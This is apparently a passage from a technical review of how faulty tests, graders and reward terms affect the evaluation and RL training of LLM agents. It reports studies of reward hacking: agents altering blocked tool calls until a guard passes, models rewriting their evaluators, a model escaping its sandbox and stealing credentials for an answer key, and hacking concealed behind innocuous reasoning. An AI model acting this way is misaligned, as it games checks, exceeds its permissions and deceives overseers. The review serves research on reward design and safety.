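OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 independent runs, and it had at least six experienced engineers review each one. A task that rejects correct solutions is likely to look like one the model cannot solve, so faulty tests are overrepresented in this sample. The finding amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500 if the other 362 are all sound. That is still a high rate for a benchmark in which three experts had already screened each problem.

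OpenAI was auditing both its own model and its own benchmark. The model's failures look less serious if the tests are at fault, but the result also reflects badly on the screening OpenAI did when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks. When Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests for 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted one. One of these patches added a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two in the tests.

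### Comparisons of the final state

Comparing database states shows only what the agent changed. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to change the database and others require it to refuse a change. The comparison catches a forbidden cancellation because the booking is gone, but it can't catch an agent that cancels a booking without checking whether this is allowed, if it happens to be.

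Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often this happens in the airline tasks. They translated the airline's written rules into code that checks whether a change is allowed. For each change the agent made, they ran the code and noted which information the code had to look up. If the agent had not looked up that information earlier in the conversation, by any equivalent route, they counted a near-miss. Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the successful attempts that changed the database contained a near-miss.

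In a typical case, a customer says she booked this morning and wants to cancel. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date. She is telling the truth, so the final state is correct. These trajectories did not break the rules on who may cancel, so the 8% to 17% is not a rate of policy violations. But a dishonest customer could have obtained the same cancellation. The agent in the earlier kettle example made the same mistake when it issued a refund without opening the refund rules.

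*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a related rate for single calls rather than whole trajectories. It tested agents behind ToolGuard, which blocks calls that break a rule and whose rule-checking code Rabinovich and colleagues reused. For three agents, between 22.2% and 38.5% of the database changes that went through still came after a skipped lookup, a higher rate than without the guard. This may be because the agents responded to a blocked call by altering its arguments until it passed, without looking anything up.

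Other accepted runs do break the rules. In a case from *Soteria* (2026), a customer-service agent running on GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the airline's policy does not allow. It then canceled two reservations without checking whether the customer had already flown any part of them. The benchmark gave it full credit because cancellation was the expected action. *Soteria* counted 29 violations by this agent across the 50 airline tasks, whether or not the run succeeded.

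The comparison is still useful for detecting violations that alter the result. Rabinovich and colleagues estimate that such violations account for about a quarter of all failures in the airline tasks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that final-state scoring agreed with human labels on task correctness in about 82% of cases and on policy compliance in about 65%.

### Why the direction of the error varies

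An automatic check can reject correct work when it tests for something the task doesn't require. For example, an answer matcher that accepts only fractions will reject the right number written as a decimal. A check can also accept wrong work when it tests only part of what the task requires, as when a test suite tries two inputs and the code fails on others. A single test suite can make both errors if it requires exact wording for an error message that the task didn't specify and leaves most inputs untested.

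The type of check alone does not determine whether it will wrongly accept or wrongly reject answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based checker for logic puzzles that require a model to find a general rule. The checker looks only at how the model labels the given examples, so a model can pass by listing the labels without finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. Proof checkers have a similar limit. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses the intended problem.

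A program that grades scientific results can resist attack and still accept wrong outputs. Rajan gave an attacking agent up to an hour on each of 61 tasks that ask for outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps, and it passed none. He then took the correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, for example by rescaling them or adding noise. Five of the 40 graders accepted a corrupted output. One checks only the number of rows and the minimum value in a table, so it gives full reward even if the locations of the minimum are missing.

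Whoever writes a check usually has one solution in mind, so the check may reject other correct ones. Developers wrote many of SWE-bench's tests to accompany their own fixes and had no reason to ask whether the tests would accept a different fix. Language models can write tests that reject even the reference fix. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches found in the SWE-bench attack. Each test should pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. The causes included a wrong import path and an expected result that was the reverse of the documented behavior. Adding one of these failing tests to the suite would make it reject every correct solution, replacing a false positive with false negatives.

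Running each new test on the reference fix exposes this defect. It does not show whether the test rejects wrong patches, so Rajan also ran the tests on those. Earlier, when neither safeguard was in place, an LLM judge declared seven of eight faulty tasks repaired, but execution confirmed only one. The 61.9% comes from one model working on 11 tasks, so it is a weak estimate for other test writers. With both safeguards and newer models, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

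### When the agent can find the answer

A sound test still gives the wrong verdict if the agent can find the answer in its working environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026), on a system trained by reinforcement learning, reports auditing the training environments before the run and merging 305 further fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. SWE-Gym, a public set of programming tasks, exposed the original fix in the project's git history. Another set, SWE-rebench V2, returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Some environments instead contained tasks that no agent could reasonably solve, such as problems with an empty description.

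Agents vary widely in how often they exploit such openings. Across 13 leading models, Gupta and Joshi report exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% on tool-use tasks with scripted graders. Stricter environments reduced the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. In August 2026, METR published a report on the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

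Once an evaluator detects cheating, it still has to decide how to score the attempt. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. With estimates this far apart, a published time horizon means little unless the scoring rule is published with it.

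## How do errors in a reward change what a model learns?

An audit counts a check's errors on a fixed set of attempts. During training, the attempts change in response to the rewards, so two checks with the same error rate can produce very different policies. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the policy can learn to trigger a false positive, it may do that instead of the task.

### Random errors weaken the signal

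An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt was right. Let t be the true reward, 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. A check with false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b rewards a wrong attempt with probability a and a right one with probability 1 − b. One formula for the expected reward covers both cases:

E[r | t] = a + (1 − a − b) · t.

If a share s of the attempts is right, the average reward is a + (1 − a − b) · s. Subtracting this average removes a, and an attempt's expected advantage becomes

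(1 − a − b) · (t − s).

With a perfect check it would be t − s, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J = 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J. A grader's errors shrink the measured gap between two agents by the same factor.

Suppose the kettle agent succeeds in 25% of its attempts and is rewarded by the judge in the earlier count, with a = 0.50 and b = 0.05. The average reward is then 0.61. The expected advantage is +0.34 for a success and −0.11 for a failure, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 under an error-free reward. The update still points in the right direction on average, but it is only 45% as large and the rewards vary more by chance, so training needs more attempts.

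If a and b are both 0.5, J is zero. Right and wrong attempts then earn a reward equally often, so training favors neither. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, J is −0.1, and the expected advantage is −0.075 for a correct refund and +0.025 for an incorrect one. Training then makes correct refunds less likely, and the agent gets worse the longer it trains.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation σ of the observed rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that the gap between the expected advantages of right and wrong attempts is J/σ. A model can therefore learn at different speeds from two checks with the same J. Suppose J is 0.3 and the policy succeeds 13% of the time. If all the errors are false negatives, few attempts are rewarded, σ is about 0.19 and the gap is about 1.6. If they are all false positives, σ is 0.44 and the gap is only 0.7. In real groups of eight attempts,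 the gap is only around 25% larger with false negatives, because most groups then contain no reward. At a success rate of 90%, false positives do less harm than false negatives.

### What happens when researchers add random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with eight attempts per problem and flipped the test results at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

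| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of learning well. The two rows at J = 0.3 also suggest that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, because the remaining error falls as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. The calculation for a 13% success rate fits better, since the policy never exceeded 21%. If the low success rate explains the ordering, it may not hold for tasks that the policy usually solves. The evidence for the ordering is also limited to one pair of settings, with a difference of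 1.4 points.

According to the theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect check, and at J = 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps. The noisy runs were still behind when the experiment stopped after 1,410 updates, so it doesn't show that they catch up. The experiment also left out the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. With that penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, where the reward and the penalty balance, and longer training does not close the gap with a perfect check.

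Some models can learn with far more noise. In an experiment included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on 40% of the training questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards had no errors. Training probably still worked because right answers to different questions share methods, which the other 60% of questions kept reinforcing, while wrong answers have little in common.

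However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. The theory predicts only slower learning in that case, because J was 0.4.

Errors that affect a whole group of attempts can also do less harm than errors that affect individual attempts. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, while reversing those of 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. When all eight attempts are wrong, reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect, but reversing only one gives that wrong attempt an advantage of +2.65.

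### False positives that the policy can trigger

Many real reward errors depend on what the policy wrote. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a check for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could track the policy's true accuracy as well as its reward. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with four attempts per question. Both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a correct check.

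In one version, the check also rewarded every answer that contained "python", even if it was wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% with this check, compared with 85.6% with the correct one. When the keyword was "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%.

The models learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. For the sum above, for example, they gave −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

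Suppose this begins with a group of four attempts. One uses "python" and gets the sum wrong, one ordinary attempt gets it right, and two ordinary attempts get it wrong. The check gives the first two a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The "python" attempt has an advantage of +1, while the three ordinary attempts total −1, so the policy shifts toward "python". Once every attempt contains the word, every reward is 1, so the group has no further effect and does not push the policy back toward ordinary arithmetic.

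J does not predict this collapse. The keyword check never rejects a right answer, so b is 0 and J = 1 − a, which cannot be negative. If 5% of the wrong answers contained the keyword before training, J would start at 0.95, nearly a perfect score. It approaches zero only because the policy learns to give wrong answers that contain the keyword.

A reward with a lower initial error rate can do more damage. In another version, the check accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about the 50th update and accuracy stopped improving, even though approximate arithmetic is related to the task. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the correct answer. Fewer wrong answers qualified at the start, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the policy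 learned to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives that depend on the answer were less harmful. When the check rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at the arithmetic, but later than usual. A policy can't always find a way around such a check, and if the check rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no signal on that subject.

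### When does a trigger take over?

To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues repeated the keyword experiment with many three-token phrases. They drew the candidates from phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase they calculated its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the correct check, of the answers that contain it:

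C = (sum of the true advantages of answers with the phrase) / (number of such answers).

A positive C means answers with the phrase are right more often than average. The sign of C and the phrase's initial frequency together predicted most of the outcomes.

| Phrase at the start | Answers with it do better than average | Answers with it do worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively common | Accuracy stops below the normal level | Accuracy collapses |
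| Relatively rare | The phrase spreads and accuracy stops below the normal level | The phrase disappears and has little effect |

C is based on the true reward, so it does not account for how much reward the trigger receives. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not exploit a trigger that fired only half the time, and they attribute this to its low conditional advantage. A lower average reward could also prevent exploitation. Suppose a trigger ruins the answer, but the check accepts it half the time. The trigger then receives an average reward of 0.5, more than ordinary arithmetic does at 20% accuracy but less than at 60%. If the trigger is rare at first, the policy may become good at arithmetic before the trigger becomes common.

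Some errors are specific to particular tasks rather than to a phrase or a style. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a policy on programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that false positives did not become more common over 800 updates. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually fails the tests for other problems, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

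EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar result. Its researchers wanted a model to exploit an insecure check, but hacking never became common in any run within their budget. The gap between scores on the insecure check and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the task reward, and much of that gap came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

Checks with a general weakness performed worse. Gupta and Joshi report that, for the logic puzzles that a model can pass by listing labels, the reward and the true quality of the solutions began to diverge after about 250 updates. LLM judges can have similar weaknesses, such as approving an answer because of its opening phrase.

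### Do the conflicting results fit together?

Some studies conclude that a policy can learn from a very unreliable check, while others conclude that noisy data is destructive. Gupta and Joshi explain most of this disagreement by the kind of error involved. The studies with favorable results mostly flipped rewards at random, while the worst collapses came from false positives that the policy could trigger.

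A division of reward errors into random and exploitable ones needs a third category for errors tied to particular questions. The harm these errors do depends on whether they match mistakes the model already tends to make. In work by Zhu and Kang that the survey describes, the reference answers were wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors were not random, because they favored the model's existing mistakes, but no keyword earned a reward, so they were not exploitable in the usual sense either.

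Purely random errors can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. One study in the survey found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. It used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the reference copy, and both can turn slow learning into lower final accuracy. It also omitted the usual limit on how far a token's probability can change at once, and restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. These training choices may account for part of the loss, but they do not explain why Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy collapsed while Qwen2.5-7B's barely fell.

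Models can also learn when the theory predicts that they won't. Rewards unrelated to the answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers suggest that the gain comes from the limit on probability changes, which can strengthen habits the model already has, or from the model's general strength. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The 72.02% therefore also calls for some caution, because it comes from a related model on the same test.

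The survey's evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical. Whether errors are random or exploitable explains the largest differences, but it is still hard to predict how large the loss will be for a new model.

The kind of error also determines which remedy can work. For random errors with known rates, the formula for the expected reward can be turned around:

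corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b).

The corrected reward's average equals the true reward, but dividing by J also magnifies chance variation, fivefold at J = 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes this correction and a second one, which needs only the false-negative rate and was more stable under heavy noise. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checks. The second correction failed on reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes, and nobody had tested either correction on an exploitable error.

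For exploitable errors, Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct check for some updates. Using it for one update in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checks.

### What is known about agents

Nearly all of these experiments used single answers to short problems. Gupta and Joshi found no study that varied the errors in an agent's reward and measured the effect on training, so predictions for agents are based on the theory and audits.

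Long tasks probably make exploitable errors more dangerous, because successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the check wrongly accepts 2% of the failures. J is 0.98, but about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. With the same check and a success rate of 36%, only about 3% would be. Random false positives mostly cancel out, but if they share a shortcut, training in the 2% case reinforces that shortcut about as much as real success.

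Agents can also act on the computer that runs the check. Two training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used programming tasks in which the model could alter its own evaluator. In one study, two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stalled. In the same study, six models first learned to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two of the six began hacking within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. Hacking peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts.

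In the other study, Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts to change the evaluator failed, and the model went back to ordinary solutions. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when the problems were so hard that ordinary solutions earned little. The researchers then reduced the advantage of attempts whose internal activations resembled those of a shortcut. This lowered the hack rate to 24.9% and raised the share of solved problems to 12.0%.

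The hack rate ranges from almost 0% to almost 100% of attempts, even when the model can modify the evaluator. It depends on whether the model finds the weakness and how much reward it can get without exploiting it.

### Does learned hacking spread to other misconduct?

A model that learns to cheat a test may also become more willing to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production environments. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding. Outsiders could not check how general this result was because Anthropic had published neither the model's weights nor the full details of its training.

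The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, therefore tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on difficult programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses in the scoring. When the prompt described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most settings. When the models learned about the weaknesses only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and both GPT-OSS models did not.

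The spread to other behavior was much less consistent. In the Olmo runs based on documents, the combined misconduct score was between 5.7% and 12.8%. One evaluation, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase and reached 65% in one run. Part of the increase may have other causes. The documents raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, which did not happen in Anthropic's study. A comparison run of Olmo-7B without the weaknesses also drifted slightly in the same direction. The score of GPT-OSS-120B fell in a setting that combined documents with prompts.

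In the same experiments, when the penalty for drifting from the reference copy was stronger, Olmo-32B more often hacked while its written reasoning described an ordinary solution. A developer who looked for hacks by reading the reasoning would have missed these cases.

Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key, even after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

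In evaluations without an obvious grader, the same model seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. Its misconduct served to raise its score on the task. This change is narrower than a general turn toward harmful goals, but ordinary behavioral evaluations are also less likely to detect it.

The study deliberately used vulnerable environments, so it shows what a poorly guarded training run could produce but does not estimate what a normal one would. The comparison with the earlier checkpoint does not separate the effect of hacking from that of the extra training. Qi and colleagues only tentatively connect their results to real incidents, and call reward hacking a plausible risk factor.

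Reward hacking may spread to some new cases even without reinforcement learning. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless hacking also hacked more in cases where it was undesirable. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models did not have to generalize very far.

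Repairing the environments removes the reward for hacking, but some weaknesses are likely to remain in a large collection. Qi and colleagues recommend attacking the environments before use, monitoring the training transcripts, and adding inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that exploiting the check is acceptable so that the model does not learn hacking as a form of disobedience. Inoculation prompting may limit the spread without stopping the hacking itself. In its assessment of security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Its audits before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was, and it has since added tests, including a security task with no permitted solution.

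## When does a reward for intermediate steps leave the goal unchanged?

A bonus for intermediate steps can lead training away from the task even when the outcome check is always correct. Suppose the kettle agent earns 1 for a correct refund and 0.2 each time it looks up the order. An agent that looks up the order six times and never issues the refund earns 1.2, more than it would for the refund alone. If an attempt can last 30 turns, the agent gets the most reward by looking up the order repeatedly and issuing the refund just before the limit, which needlessly delays the customer's refund.

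Something similar happened in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the loop to a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The points were part of the game, not added by the researchers, but they had the same effect as a badly chosen bonus.

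### A bonus that the agent pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how close the state is to success. The added reward for moving from state s to the next state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. GRPO as described earlier has no discount, so γ is 1 and the added reward is the change in potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape. An agent that returns to its starting state ends at the height where it began, so it gains nothing overall from the shaping.

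In the refund example, the potential rises by 0.2 with each of the first four turns and returns to 0 when the conversation ends. The table shows the sum of the outcome reward and the shaping reward, with γ = 1.

| Turn | Potential afterwards | Reward, correct refund | Reward, refund to a gift card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer found | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2. Order opened | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
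| 3. Rules opened | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4. Refund issued | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 5. Closing message | 0 | 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 |

Both totals equal the outcome reward. A second lookup of the same order earns nothing, because the potential stays at 0.4. An agent that finds the customer and looks up the order six times collects 0.4, then loses it when it runs out of turns. With γ = 0.99, each repeated lookup would reduce the reward by 0.004.

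### Why the best policy stays the same

Take an attempt that passes through the states s₀ to s_N and earns the task reward rᵢ at step i. Its return U is the sum of γⁱ · rᵢ. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the return with shaping:

U_Φ = Σ γⁱ · [rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once, when the agent enters the state, and subtracted once, when it leaves. These terms cancel (the sum telescopes), so if Φ(s_N) = 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect where it starts, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

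The proof requires the bonus to use the same discount as the return. The potential must also depend only on the state and be zero wherever an attempt ends. Grześ gives an example that breaks the last condition, in which an agent chooses between an end state with reward 0 and potential 1,000 and another with reward 100 and potential 10. With γ = 1 and the potentials not reset to zero, the first choice yields 1,000 and the second 110, so the agent learns to prefer the end state with reward 0. The potential must also be zero when a turn limit ends the attempt. Otherwise the agent with six lookups would keep its 0.4.

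Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, a designer can't rule out that any other form of added reward will make a worse policy optimal. Such a reward is not always harmful, though. For example, a small one-time reward for opening the order changes little if every successful refund requires opening it.

### With one advantage per attempt, the shaping disappears

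All attempts in a GRPO group start from the same state, so potential-based shaping lowers each attempt's total reward by the same Φ(s₀). The group average falls by that amount too, and the standard deviation does not change, so every advantage is the same as it would be without shaping. *PhysEDA* (2026), a chip-design paper, also notes that the baseline cancels the starting potential.

If the potential is not zero at the end of an episode, part of the bonus remains in the total reward. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) derives a bonus for good reasoning from a potential, and under GRPO the summed bonus reduces to the score of the finished response. Only correct answers earn this bonus, so a policy that is always right can still be optimal, but the ranking of imperfect policies can change. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.5 plus half its reasoning score,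 and a wrong answer earns 0. A model that is right 70% of the time with reasoning scores of 0.9 earns 0.665 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time with scores of 0.3 earns 0.52.

Shaping can affect learning when each turn gets its own credit. Many methods credit a turn with all rewards from that turn onward. With γ = 1, these rewards add up to the outcome reward minus Φ(s), where s is the state before the turn. The potential acts as the baseline b in the REINFORCE formula, with a separate value for each state. Because the potential does not depend on the action the agent takes next, it leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the random variation in the updates.

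Suppose agents that have opened the refund rules go on to succeed 60% of the time. A potential of 0.6 is then a suitable baseline for turn 4, so the correct refund call receives +0.4 and the gift-card call receives −0.6. GRPO's group average cannot provide this baseline. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the average estimates only the value of the initial state, but the advantage of a later action depends on the value of the state in which the agent takes it.

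This protection fails if a method credits each turn only with its own reward, because the potentials cancel only when rewards are summed over the rest of the attempt. In the gift-card run, the faulty refund call would receive +0.2 and the closing message −0.8, so training would penalize the wrong turn.

Wiewiora proved a related equivalence for Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for each state s and then training without shaping. Given the same experiences, the two learners make the same updates. If they choose actions by the differences between the estimates, they also choose with the same probabilities. The potential is a first guess at the value of each state, which training corrects. GRPO stores no such estimates, so it has none to initialize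 this way.

### The same optimum, but not the same speed

An agent can learn slowly even with an ideal potential, because learning speed also depends on its initial value estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0.01, but did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or +1. If all estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognize the best one, and if they start too low, it may repeat the first mediocre action it finds.

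A potential that misjudges the route can also have little benefit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained small navigation agents that saw only the cells around them. On a map with one opening in a line of lava, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open path than with the outcome reward alone. A potential based on straight-line distance did not detectably change learning speed, and it more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

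Resetting the potential to 0 at the end of an attempt probably contributes to those deaths. The potential started at −1 and rose toward 0 at the goal, so any step that ended the attempt raised it to 0 at once. Halfway along the route, a step into lava earned about +0.5 from the shaping, while the best step toward the goal earned about +0.12. The agent gained nothing by dying over the whole attempt, but a policy early in training may not have learned that yet. A support agent whose potential is minus the number of steps remaining would have a similar incentive to end conversations early.

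On another map, some agents with the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even with the shortest-path potential. The gains can also be small in more complex settings. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, although they were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping terms.

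### What carries over to LLM agents

The proof still applies when an LLM agent sees only part of its environment's state, because the potentials cancel in every attempt regardless of what the agent could see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to policies with a limited view. The potential can also use information hidden from the agent, such as the contents of the shop's database. A potential computed from the conversation alone may be less useful because the recorded text can omit facts that affect the outcome, as Zhang notes.

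The state can also be the full history, as in *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which defines potentials on the history before each action. But a history never repeats, because every turn makes it longer, so a badly designed potential could rise by 0.2 at every repeated lookup. After six lookups the agent would have collected 1.2, which it would lose at the end. The best policy is still to issue the correct refund, but a method that credits each turn only with rewards from the next few turns could learn to keep repeating the lookup.

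The potential does not have to be accurate, so an LLM judge could supply it. A fixed but biased judge would make learning slower or faster without changing the best policy. However, the terms cancel only if a state has the same score when the agent enters it and when it leaves. If the judge's scores vary from call to call, the program should therefore get one score for each state and reuse it.

The standard guarantee does not directly apply when the judge is trained along with the policy. For this reason, *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on output length, recommends training the potential beforehand and keeping it fixed. Müller and Kudenko note that classical results do allow potentials that change over time, though shaping is then no longer equivalent to setting initial values. Scoring each attempt from beginning to end with one frozen copy of the judge preserves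 the cancellation within that attempt.

Some methods use potentials without keeping the guarantee that the goal stays unchanged. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and web shopping. In one household task, the agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. A failed attempt may still have opened the right cabinet, but credit based only on the outcome would penalize that step like any other. PGPO sets the potential of each observation to the average return of all attempts in the group that reached it. It gives more credit to actions that lead to observations with a higher potential.

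Zheng and colleagues standardize these differences among actions taken from the same observation and add them as a separate advantage. The terms no longer telescope, and the paper does not claim that the best policy stays the same. The method also adds no signal when every attempt in a group earns 0, because every potential is then 0. Yet PGPO gives the potential term its greatest weight on such tasks.

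The guarantee is also about the best possible policy, which a training run of a few hundred updates is unlikely to reach. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore still produce quite different models when training stops.

### Format, length and tool-call terms

Many common additions to the outcome reward do not have the potential-based form. A milestone bonus, for example, rewards the agent once for each intermediate goal it reaches and never subtracts that reward later. This prevents the repeated-lookup loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which trajectories receive the most reward.

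The four checkpoints in the refund example work this way. Suppose an agent follows all the steps and issues the correct refund 60% of the time. It earns 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90 on average. Another agent takes the order number from the customer's message, skips the customer lookup and succeeds 80% of the time. It earns only 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.70 on average, so training would favor the first agent even though it succeeds less often.

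A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly is more dangerous because it can favor long attempts. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with a bonus for every step closer to the goal and no deduction for steps away from it. Moving back and forth between two cells forever then earns a total of about 2 after discounting, while the task earns at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. The agents were small navigation networks, not language models, but an LLM agent that gets a bonus for each lookup has the same incentive.

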